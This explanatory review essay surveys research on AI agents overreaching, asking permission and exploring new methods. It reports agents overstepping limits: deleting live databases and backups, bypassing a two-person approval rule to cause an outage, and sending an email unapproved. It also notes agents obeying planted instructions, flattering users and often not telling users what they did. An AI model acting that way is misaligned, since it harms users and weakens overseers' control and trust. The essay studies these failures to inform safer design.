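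Agents overreached more often when they worked on running systems. In seven of the nine areas that Ji and colleagues tested, mostly involving a single file, branch or similar item, agents did more than necessary in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. In the two areas that involved running systems, such as directing traffic or managing capacity, the rates were 59.8% and 77.2%. One of those two areas was small, so its exact rate is uncertain, but the difference is plausible because a change to a shared system affects more than the item the user named. A tool that rebooks eight calendars at once has the same problem.

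*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the meeting example. It gave agents 44 tasks in realistic copies of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. Even with instructions for each service and a list of safety rules, agents did something unsafe in 7% to 33% of runs on the safety tasks. Some of these actions came from obeying instructions planted in a document, so the rates do not measure overreach alone. In OpenClaw, a framework that all six models used, the models that completed more tasks were not consistently safer.

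### Was the agent trying something new?

In 2026 a coding agent running in Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that ran a system car-rental businesses relied on. According to Ji and colleagues, the user wanted the agent to work only in a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit. The founder said the deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups, which Qu and colleagues note were on the same storage volume as the database.

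The agent seems to have been wrong about where it was working, an error much like the wrong guesses in Ji and colleagues' test. It was not choosing between a promising new method and a familiar one. A rule against unfamiliar methods would probably not have saved the database, because deleting data is an ordinary operation, but a separate backup or a required confirmation might have.

Other incidents have different causes. Li and colleagues mention an agent that deleted hundreds of emails after losing a safety instruction from its user. The instruction disappeared when the agent's software shortened the conversation to fit what the model can read at once. OpenAI's suggestion to keep the agreed scope in a structured record outside the conversation would address this directly.

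*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more cases. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on all changes. The instruction was clear, but it is hard to know whether the agent had lost track of it or went ahead regardless. In the other case, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug and had inherited an engineer's permissions. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent may have chosen an unusual way to fix the bug, but it was able to do that much damage only because it had the engineer's access.

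None of the four is a clear case of exploration. The closest in the tests is the forbidden shortcut in Zhang and colleagues' study, where an agent skips a slow but permitted method for a quicker one. An assistant might choose the scheduling tool for the same reason. But the overall rates combine such shortcuts with misunderstandings, outdated instructions and planted commands, so we can't tell from them how much overreach comes from trying new methods.

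Making an assistant stick to familiar methods would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. Naming the exact item, preserving the user's limits and restricting the agent's permissions would help more. These measures would also make exploration safer, since an agent with access only to a test calendar can try the scheduling tool without deleting anyone's documents.

### What users complain about

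Users' complaints come from their own work rather than from test situations that researchers chose. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They used a language model to search the posts for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, and it found 6,623. The table shows some of the categories of these cases.

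| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Expanded the task without being asked | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Complaints about unrequested expansion were about six times as common as complaints about needless questions. But complaints are a biased sample, so this ratio doesn't show that agents should ask more often. People are more likely to post after something unusual, frustrating or expensive. Someone whose agent has rewritten half a project is probably more likely to write about it than someone who has clicked "yes" for the tenth time that morning. The figures are also shares of complaints, so 7.5% does not mean that agents expand 7.5% of tasks.

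Mittal and colleagues checked this by surveying 73 experienced users, each of whom read about five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. How high a failure ranked by frequency on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many of these users had experienced it. For example, excessive praise or apology made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, and nobody in the survey mentioned it when asked to recall a failure, but 13 of the 16 people who read a description of it said they had experienced it.

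The survey also helps explain why so few people complain about needless questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, users rated their severity at 1.9 on average, one of the lowest scores for any failure. A mild annoyance can still take up a lot of time if it happens often, and complaints would not reveal that.

Overreach may be missing from the complaints because users didn't notice it. Users expected the most serious failures, including serious steps taken without permission, to be the hardest to notice. Someone who never finds out that an agent opened a private file can't complain about it. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that people found in a validation sample.

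The complaints can't show how often agents overreach or how often they should ask. They are better evidence of what bothers people, mainly programmers, enough to write about it. The posts came largely from communities about coding tools and running models on one's own computer, and people who use an assistant for email and calendars may have different complaints.

### Does training for caution last?

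Developers usually train a model in several stages, and a later stage can undo the effects of an earlier one. Past research on chatbots found that further training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training data are harmless. An agent needs a different kind of caution, because most risky tasks are legitimate and the agent should carry them out carefully instead of refusing.

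*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this with 144 tasks using simulated tools. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. A careful agent would look up the medical records first. In another, a user with a full disk asks the agent to free up as much space as possible, and the agent has to work out that it shouldn't delete important files. Other language models gave each run separate scores for safety and helpfulness.

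Before any extra training, all 19 open models that Plaut examined tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Their developers had already trained at least some of them for safety, but that training apparently did not carry over to tool use.

Plaut then trained four small models with direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model pairs of responses and makes it more likely to produce the better one. Some models learned from pairs chosen for safety, some from pairs chosen for helpfulness, and some from one set and then the other. The measure of how much caution survived was

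persistence = (S→H − H) / (S − H),

where S is the safety score after safety training only, H is the score after helpfulness training only, and S→H is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The average result was 84%. If helpfulness training alone had led to a safety score of 1 and safety training alone to a score of 2, for example, doing both in that order would have led to 1.84.

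This is encouraging, but the method may have favoured this result. Direct preference optimization discourages large changes from a model's starting point, which in the second stage was the model already trained to be cautious. Plaut chose this arrangement because it resembles the usual order of training, and tested two strengths of the limit on change. Longer or more forceful training might still remove more of the caution. The models were also much smaller than those in today's leading assistants.

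Across all the ways of training, models that scored higher for safety scored lower for helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training for both at once gave a result on the same line, so it did not improve the tradeoff. In the training data, agents that looked up the relevant information and then gave the user clear options, without acting, usually had perfect safety scores and high helpfulness scores. The models did not learn to do this consistently.

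Caution that survives more training may still fail with new tools, as it did for Kovalenko and Redchych's model. Plaut's models faced tasks they had not seen in training, but those tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks. A developer who wants an assistant to be careful with the scheduling tool would need to test it with tools it was not trained on, and repeat the test after each later stage of training.

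## When should an agent ask first?

An agent that asked before every step would rarely go beyond what its user allowed, but the user would spend much of the day answering its questions. The usual rule for choosing when to ask goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated how likely they were to want an appointment. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

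### The act-or-ask rule

In its simplest form, the rule is to act without asking when

chance of being wrong × loss if wrong < cost of a question.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear out old files, and there is a 5% chance that the user wants to keep one of the files it has picked. Suppose also that interrupting the user with a question counts as a loss of 1, moving the wrong file to the trash as a loss of 2, because the user can get it back, and deleting it permanently as a loss of 200. Moving the files to the trash has an expected loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which is less than the loss from asking, so the assistant should act. Deleting them permanently has an expected loss of 0.05 × 200 = 10, so it should ask first.

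Horvitz's full version also allows for doing nothing. Suppose that removing an unwanted file is worth 5 to the user, leaving it alone is worth 0, and the user always answers questions correctly. The best choice then depends on how likely the user is to want the file gone.

| Action | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the trash | Below 20% | 20% to 50% | Above 50% |
| Delete for good | Below 20% | 20% to 99.5% | Above 99.5% |

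These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is focused on another task, while failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. LookOut also let users set the thresholds.

Newer methods estimate the value of each question separately. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs how much an answer should improve the result against the effort of giving it. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller that also predicts the risk of a critical error for each option.

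Such estimates do not always save the user effort. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method of Dong and colleagues for simulated customer service. Agents using it scored 30.7 on a 100-point scale of user effort, compared with 29.5 for agents that could ask without limit. A plain limit of one to three questions cut user effort by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score. But the users were simulated, and the limit did not apply to confirmations that the business required, so the result provides little evidence about dropping questions that prevent serious harm.

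### What the calculation leaves out

The rule requires a probability, and nobody has a good estimate for an unfamiliar method. If the chance that the scheduling tool deletes the attached documents could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, and the loss is 200, the expected loss is between 0.2 and 10. Under the rule, the agent should go ahead at the low end of that range and ask first at the high end.

Horvitz also counts only an outcome's value to the user. Suppose that moving a meeting to the wrong time causes a loss of 4 for the user and for each of eight guests, and that the chance of error is 5%. The expected loss is 0.2 for the user alone and 1.8 for all nine people. If the loss from interrupting the user with a question is between those two figures, the assistant should act when it counts only the user and ask when it counts everyone. Even if it asks, the user can't really consent on behalf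 of the guests.

The rule is also a problem for long tasks because it applies to one decision at a time. An agent with a 5% chance of a small mistake at each of 30 steps might never have reason to ask, yet it has a 79% chance of making at least one, and later steps may build on that mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to Horvitz's approach.

Several harmless-looking steps can also add up to something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem isn't visible in the request.

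The most fundamental objection to weighing expected benefits against risks is that an agent needs permission however large the benefit. A user who asks an assistant to review calendar conflicts has not asked it to move anything, even if they would almost certainly agree. Adding a penalty for acting without permission doesn't solve this, because a large enough expected benefit would outweigh the penalty, and an overconfident agent expects large benefits. OpenAI's rule that an agent must stay within its agreed scope avoids this problem, but people leave many permissions unstated, so the agent still has to judge what a request covers.

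### How models judge what they may do

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this judgment with 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. A model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 matched pairs, the two scenarios were meant to differ in only one feature. For example, the user asks an assistant to clean up generated files, and the assistant is about to move a file to the trash in one scenario and delete it permanently in the other.

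Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times, and three computer-science students judged every scenario once. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often the models and the students' majority chose to act when each feature changed.

| Change | Fall among models | Fall among students |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the user did not request the action | 78 to 100 | 8 |
| Stakes: a mistake would be costly | 0 to 65 | 10 |
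| Reversibility: nobody can undo the action | 17 to 63 | 10 |
| Visibility: other people will see the result | −2 to 17 | 0 |

Models treated scope as an almost absolute limit. The students were more flexible. In 8 of the 12 pairs about scope, most students would still have acted without a request. The other effects are less certain because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those 13 pairs, the effect of stakes fell from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

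The students' verdicts are an unreliable standard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose. All three agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally also wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words. It matched the majority verdict 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, although its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model's decisions depend on the right things.

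The format of the question also affected how often models chose to act. Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent ways, for instance with the options in a different order or worded like a policy. The frequency changed by up to 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

Most worrying, all ten models asked less often when they had to carry out the same 48 tasks with simulated tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 19.2% to 15.8%. The models could always ask, but the instructions no longer mentioned permission or showed a proposed action, and either change might explain the drop. Whatever the cause, developers can't rely on a model's answers about hypothetical actions to predict how often it will check with users.

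Asking also helped only when the question was clear. When an agent stopped to ask, Pochampally replied with a simple go-ahead. Agents acted after 117 of 120 plain requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing, which a go-ahead does not answer.

Models did far better when a written rule settled the matter. The three that Pochampally tested this way were 97% to 100% accurate. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out what the user has allowed, which the user can often state beforehand.

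### Why people stop reading permission requests

The act-or-ask rule depends on users reading the question. People who see many similar requests get used to them, which psychologists call habituation, and start approving them automatically.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request, and only 13.6% blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

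Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

Habituation changes the calculation for the file because asking prevents only the mistakes that the user catches. A question about permanent deletion is therefore worth 10 multiplied by the share caught. That is 1.7 if users catch 17% of mistakes, which is enough to justify asking, but only 0.5 if they catch 5%, which isn't. The expected loss is still 10 in that case, so the assistant needs another safeguard, such as moving the file to the trash.

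Tired users may also turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

An assistant that learns from approvals could mistake this fatigue for a preference. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as lasting consent, and they want users to be able to reject one action without ruling out the whole approach. For example, a user who refuses the scheduling tool for a job interview may be happy to use it for a team lunch.

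### Letting users write the rules

Rules set in advance could spare people most of these decisions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

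One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions that fell outside these categories ran automatically.

| Result | User decides every action | Model checks first | User writes rules |
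|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and an "allow" rule let the other 15 through. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing useful, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

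Approval varied considerably by action. Nearly everyone in all three groups approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. People were most reluctant to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. In the first group, 21% approved this, as did 48% of those asked in the third.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible, because a person can decide that an unrequested lounge pass is a good idea. Yan measured whether the task called for an action, not whether the action did harm. But people in the third group also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

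The comparison between the first and third groups is fairly solid. The gap from the second group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, but leaving them out made the gaps slightly larger. The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, although they did not report feeling more in control than the others.

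### Agreeing the scope and checking along the way

People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. The higher figure suggests that people read plans before answering, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous steps, because many of the rejected plans may just not have suited the user.

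For the meeting, the assistant could ask once, at the start, whether it may use the new tool, rebook all eight guests and risk losing the attached documents. This question is more specific than Yan's four categories. The answer would also give the model an explicit rule, and Pochampally's models did best when they had one.

An agreement at the start of a task can't cover everything that goes wrong later. Zhou and colleagues calculated when an agent should pause during a long task to minimize the total time users spend checking its work and fixing mistakes. In a test with 48 people, participants finished 13.54% faster with these checkpoints than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. The test measured time rather than harm. An agent should also ask before any step where a mistake couldn't be undone, even if no checkpoint is scheduled there.

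### Showing the consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better preview leads to better decisions. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups and showed each group a different amount of information. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
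| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect (for example, that the attachment contains raw invoices) may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance. People took twice as long as with the short description and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably miss more in real use, where unsafe requests are much rarer and users see far more than 12 requests.

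A preview is also only as accurate as the system's prediction of what will happen. Hossain and colleagues built software that detected 89.2% of such violations in a separate test. If the scheduling tool's preview left out the documents, it might make the user more confident in a bad decision.

### Trial runs and undo

In a dry run, the agent simulates its plan and shows the expected changes before making any, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. This could reveal that the scheduling tool deletes documents even if nobody thought to ask. There is little direct evidence on whether dry runs improve users' decisions. Waghmare and Sufi found that two file previews left the files unchanged, as intended, but they warn that a database command that looks like a simple lookup can still change data. A separate test environment, or sandbox, limits such accidents, though *Reframing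 LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that it works only if someone has configured it correctly.

The last alternative is to act and let the user reverse the result. This reduces the loss from a mistake, as moving a file to the trash does in the first example. Yan suggests letting the user cancel a reversible action during a short countdown or undo it afterward, but did not test this.

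Undo often reverses less than it seems to, and this isn't limited to messages people have already read. Waghmare and Sufi found that the standard way to undo a saved change in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, failed to restore everything when a merge was in progress. They also simulated saving copies before additions to files in recorded runs, which removed only one of 1,904 approval requests from the ordinary runs.

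An undo option can also make an agent less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents with tools that gave them incomplete information. In one setting, four of the agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. This is reasonable under the act-or-ask rule only if the user finds out in time to reverse a mistake. Of the 12 agents that acted in another setting, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted.

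## How do users react when an assistant tries something new?

An assistant's exploration achieves little if people ignore its suggestions or stop using it. Experiments on these reactions mostly test suggestions, where people tolerate a fair amount of novelty. They are much less tolerant of it when an agent acts.

### Advice from an algorithm that explores

*Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test. Participants played a bandit game, choosing one of ten boxes in each of 70 rounds to try to collect as many points as possible. Everyone played three games alone, then three more either alone or with advice from one of three algorithms. The researchers analysed data from 587 of the 600 people who finished.

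Like UCB, each algorithm recommended the box with the highest value of

estimated average + φ × uncertainty.

The exploitative algorithm used a φ of 0.4, the balanced one 1.4 and the exploratory one 3.3. Suppose a player has opened one box nine times, leaving it with an estimated average of 60 and an uncertainty of about 3. An unopened box has an estimate of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. The exploitative algorithm scores the boxes at 61 and 54 and recommends the familiar one. The exploratory algorithm scores them at 70 and 83 and recommends the unopened one. In simulations without people, these two algorithms each earned about 61 points per round, so neither gave worse advice overall.

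| Adviser | Choices that matched the advice, out of 70 | Rated helpfulness (0 to 1) | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.9 |
| Exploitative | 57 | 0.67 | 60.4 |
| Balanced | 54 | 0.65 | 60.8 |
| Exploratory | 35 | 0.45 | 60.0 |

Some of the gap in matches is coincidence, because an exploitative algorithm often recommends what the player would have picked anyway. To account for this, Bao and colleagues used each person's first three games to estimate how they would have chosen without advice, and people were still reluctant to follow exploratory advice. They were most willing to follow an adviser that explored less than they did, rather than one whose habits resembled their own, perhaps because they took consistency as a sign of expertise.

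The exploratory adviser's gain of 1.1 points over no advice could be due to chance, as could the differences among the three advised groups. TU Dresden's *New Publication in the Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* (2025) says that exploratory advice led to better outcomes, but these figures don't establish that.

When players ignored the exploratory algorithm's advice to open a box, it kept recommending that box, because the algorithms learned only from opened boxes and the box kept its score of 83. The published version of the study, *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm‐Guided Exploration* (2025), reports that people were reluctant to follow the recommendation whether or not they had ignored it before. It also warns that advice can make people's behavior less varied. In the 2022 figures, players with an exploitative adviser switched boxes 15 times per game, compared with 22 for players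 without advice. Players with the exploratory adviser switched 26 times, which was not clearly more than players without advice.

The players saw only a yellow square around the recommended box, with no explanation. They might have followed exploratory advice more often if they had known its purpose, since people in the recommender experiment trusted the version with labelled items more.

Even people who want something new may not turn to an AI system for it. *Human for Exploration, AI for Exploitation* (Zhang and Chaxel, 2024) reports three experiments in which consumers were less willing to rely on AI for exploring than for exploiting. The paper attributes this to how much importance people give to creativity and reliability in each case.

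### Where people welcome new options

People accept some exploration when familiar options remain available. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes an experiment in which more than 600 people looked for a film to watch. The system recommended five films at a time, of which zero to five were chosen at random. With one or two random films, people did not rate the recommendations significantly lower for relevance, helpfulness or transparency. With three or more, the ratings fell and people interacted with the list much less, which would also leave the system with less to learn from.

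An assistant that moves a meeting usually picks one method, so the user doesn't see familiar alternatives beside it. The assistant could instead list the scheduling tool alongside several familiar ways to move the meeting.

Brainstorming should be a good setting for exploration, because people want new ideas. In *Deepening ideas vs. exploring new ones* (Komura and Yamada, 2026), 148 people took turns with GPT-4.1 to suggest ways for a café to increase its sales. The participant and the AI each contributed up to 20 ideas. The AI developed existing ideas for one group, introduced new themes for another, and switched between the two at random for a third. Afterwards, participants selected the ideas they would want to adopt.

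| Measure | Deepening | Broadening | Random mix | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's competence | 4.79 | 4.04 | 4.16 | Yes |
| Trust in its ethics and sincerity | 4.82 | 4.26 | 4.21 | Yes |
| AI ideas selected | 6.98 | 5.22 | 6.20 | Yes, between deepening and broadening |
| Participant's own ideas selected | 6.25 | 6.22 | 4.85 | No |
| All ideas selected | 13.23 | 11.44 | 11.04 | No |
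| Likeability | 3.57 | 3.43 | 3.45 | No |

People trusted the deepening partner more than the broadening one and selected more of its ideas. Only 8% of its users found its behavior unclear, compared with 28% of the broadening partner's users. As in the box experiment, people seem to have trusted the system whose next move they could predict.

This doesn't show that deepening produced better ideas. Nobody rated originality, and people tended to select ideas that resembled the others in the session. When Komura and Yamada analysed all 5,848 ideas together, allowing for features such as similarity and position on the screen, the AI's strategy made no clear difference to whether people selected an idea. The two strategies also overlapped, because the broadening partner began to build on earlier ideas once it ran out of columns for new themes, and the deepening partner moved to a new theme once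 the current one had nine ideas.

CoQuest, an earlier system that suggests research questions, had the opposite result, with users preferring a broad search. Komura and Yamada point out that CoQuest presented several questions at once for people to compare, while theirs contributed one idea per turn. A new theme is easy to pass over in a list, but in a conversation it can look as if the partner has ignored what the user just said.

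### Acting without a preview

Users react differently when the system acts on their behalf. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer-science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated each from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
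| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without showing it to them, although most thought the text was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without permission. Eight students showed a milder form in the planning task, where they were surprised that the agent had saved a file.

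High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. A student could lose a grade by submitting the wrong assignment, but the agent only reported which file was ready, and the student could check it. The email, by contrast, reached another person, and nobody could take it back.

The agent may have had permission to send the email. The task was to write and send it, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still expected a pause for review. The students apparently wanted to approve the last step separately from the task. The email also had the lowest rating for success, which may explain some of the lost trust, as may the fact that everyone did the tasks in the same order. The study is good evidence that people dislike not seeing the final step, but weaker evidence that they mind unauthorised actions more than errors, because it did not compare the two directly.

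The scheduling tool's notices to the eight guests have the same two features as the email. Showing the user a draft would address the students' complaint, though users may stop reading drafts just as they stop reading permission requests. A bad first trial may also affect other tasks. Pochampally and colleagues cite work by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) suggesting that people carry their expectations of an assistant from one task to the next and revise them slowly.

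### Switching the assistant off

An assistant that keeps offering unwanted help may lose the chance to offer any. Mayer and Steyvers tested this with a deliberately annoying assistant in *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*. In 40 trials, 198 people judged which column of a moving grid produced the most black squares. The assistant's advice was right 80% of the time. Some people got it only on request, while others got pop-ups on every trial, on a random half of trials or on the hardest half. Each pop-up made them wait six seconds before answering.

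The number of recent pop-ups predicted when people would switch the assistant off, and trial difficulty predicted when they would switch it back on. People with access to the assistant gave fewer correct answers per minute than people without it, even though using it well would have made them more productive. They followed its advice too often on easy trials and too rarely on hard ones.

These pop-ups interrupted users rather than trying new methods, but the same timing probably matters for both. For example, someone whose emails always get quick replies has little reason to hear about a scheduling tool, but the suggestion is more useful when three colleagues haven't answered after two days.

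People can also like unprompted help if they have set the terms. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles with an AI that could make moves for them. In one version, they pressed a button for help. In the other, they chose beforehand how long they had to be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make. Performance was similar, but people viewed the AI more positively in the second version. However, the AI always followed the shortest solution, so the result doesn't show how people would react if an intervention they had agreed to went wrong.

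### The best policy when users may leave

*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) calculates what a service should do when dissatisfied users leave for good. One example is a publisher deciding how many newsletters to send. The publisher benefits from sending more, but each reader has a hidden limit and unsubscribes if the publisher exceeds it.

The publisher might be expected to start low and raise the number until it gets close to each reader's limit. But if the limit never changes and exceeding it once loses the reader, the best policy is to pick one number and keep it. That number is the x that maximises

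r(x) × (1 − F(x)),

where r(x) is the value of sending x newsletters and F(x) is the share of readers whose limit is below x.

Suppose readers' limits range evenly from 0 to 10 newsletters a week, and each newsletter is worth one point for every reader who stays. Sending five a week keeps half the readers and earns 2.5 points a week per original reader, the highest possible. Sending three keeps 70% and earns 2.1. If the publisher sends three in the first week and five from then on, it loses 0.4 points per original reader in the first week and gains nothing later. If a reader stays at three, the publisher learns only that their limit is at least three, and it can learn more only by risking losing that reader.

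The policy is best for the publisher, but it drives away half the readers in the first week. A provider that cares about those readers would have to count their loss separately.

The answer is more cautious if readers' limits change at random from week to week, because every mailing is then a new risk. If the publisher values each week's reward 10% less than the previous week's, the best constant number in this example falls from 5 to about 2.4.

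Experimenting becomes worthwhile when users give a warning before they leave. In this version of the model, a reader who gets too many newsletters may ignore them rather than leave, and the publisher notices. The publisher's best policy is to raise and lower the number to narrow down the reader's limit. It should stop before finding the exact limit and stay at the highest number it knows to be safe, because another test would risk more than it could gain. The publisher can start above the constant level if readers rarely leave after one bad week, but should start below it if they usually leave and it values the future highly.

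The model fits an assistant only loosely, since unfamiliarity doesn't make a method more valuable. Warnings probably do play the same role, though. If a user complains about the scheduling tool, the assistant can go back to email. It loses that chance when the user quietly returns to arranging meetings by hand, so it should take fewer risks with people who rarely give feedback.

### When a more accurate version does worse

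People who use a system for long enough learn where it fails, and a change can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors are among elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks.

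One study used a game in which people sorted boxes with an AI partner. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, but they earned nothing for that box. Suppose the AI is 80% accurate and fails only on blue squares, which the player has learned not to trust it with. An update makes it 85% accurate, but all its errors are now on other boxes. The table shows what happens over 100 boxes.

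| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| After it, with old habits | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| After it, with new habits | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

After the update, the player loses almost everything at first, then does slightly better than before once they have learned where the new errors are. In the real experiment, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. When the update introduced new errors, players did worse than they would have with no update. When it raised accuracy by the same amount without introducing new errors, they did better.

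Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example above it is 65 out of 80, or 81%. They also trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were more accurate, but their compatibility with the earlier ones was only 40% to 76%.

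A developer can make an update more compatible with the old version by adding a training penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. Up to a point, the penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further improvement could require a significant loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to individual users, who rely on the system for different cases. In one test, using the best version for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, though the gains varied widely.

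These results concern systems that give answers, but users' habits matter for agents too. A user who knows that the assistant moves meetings by email has no reason to check the attachments. If the assistant switches to the scheduling tool, it may move more meetings successfully, but more lost documents may go unnoticed.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) includes two relevant rules among its 18. Designers should limit disruptive changes when a system updates or adapts, and tell users when its capabilities change. One music service followed the first rule by refreshing only the list of songs just below the user's selection and keeping the list above it the same. Under the second rule, telling users only that the assistant has improved could make them less careful just as their old habits stop working. It would be more useful to tell them, for example,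 that the assistant now moves meetings with the scheduling tool and that they should check their attachments.

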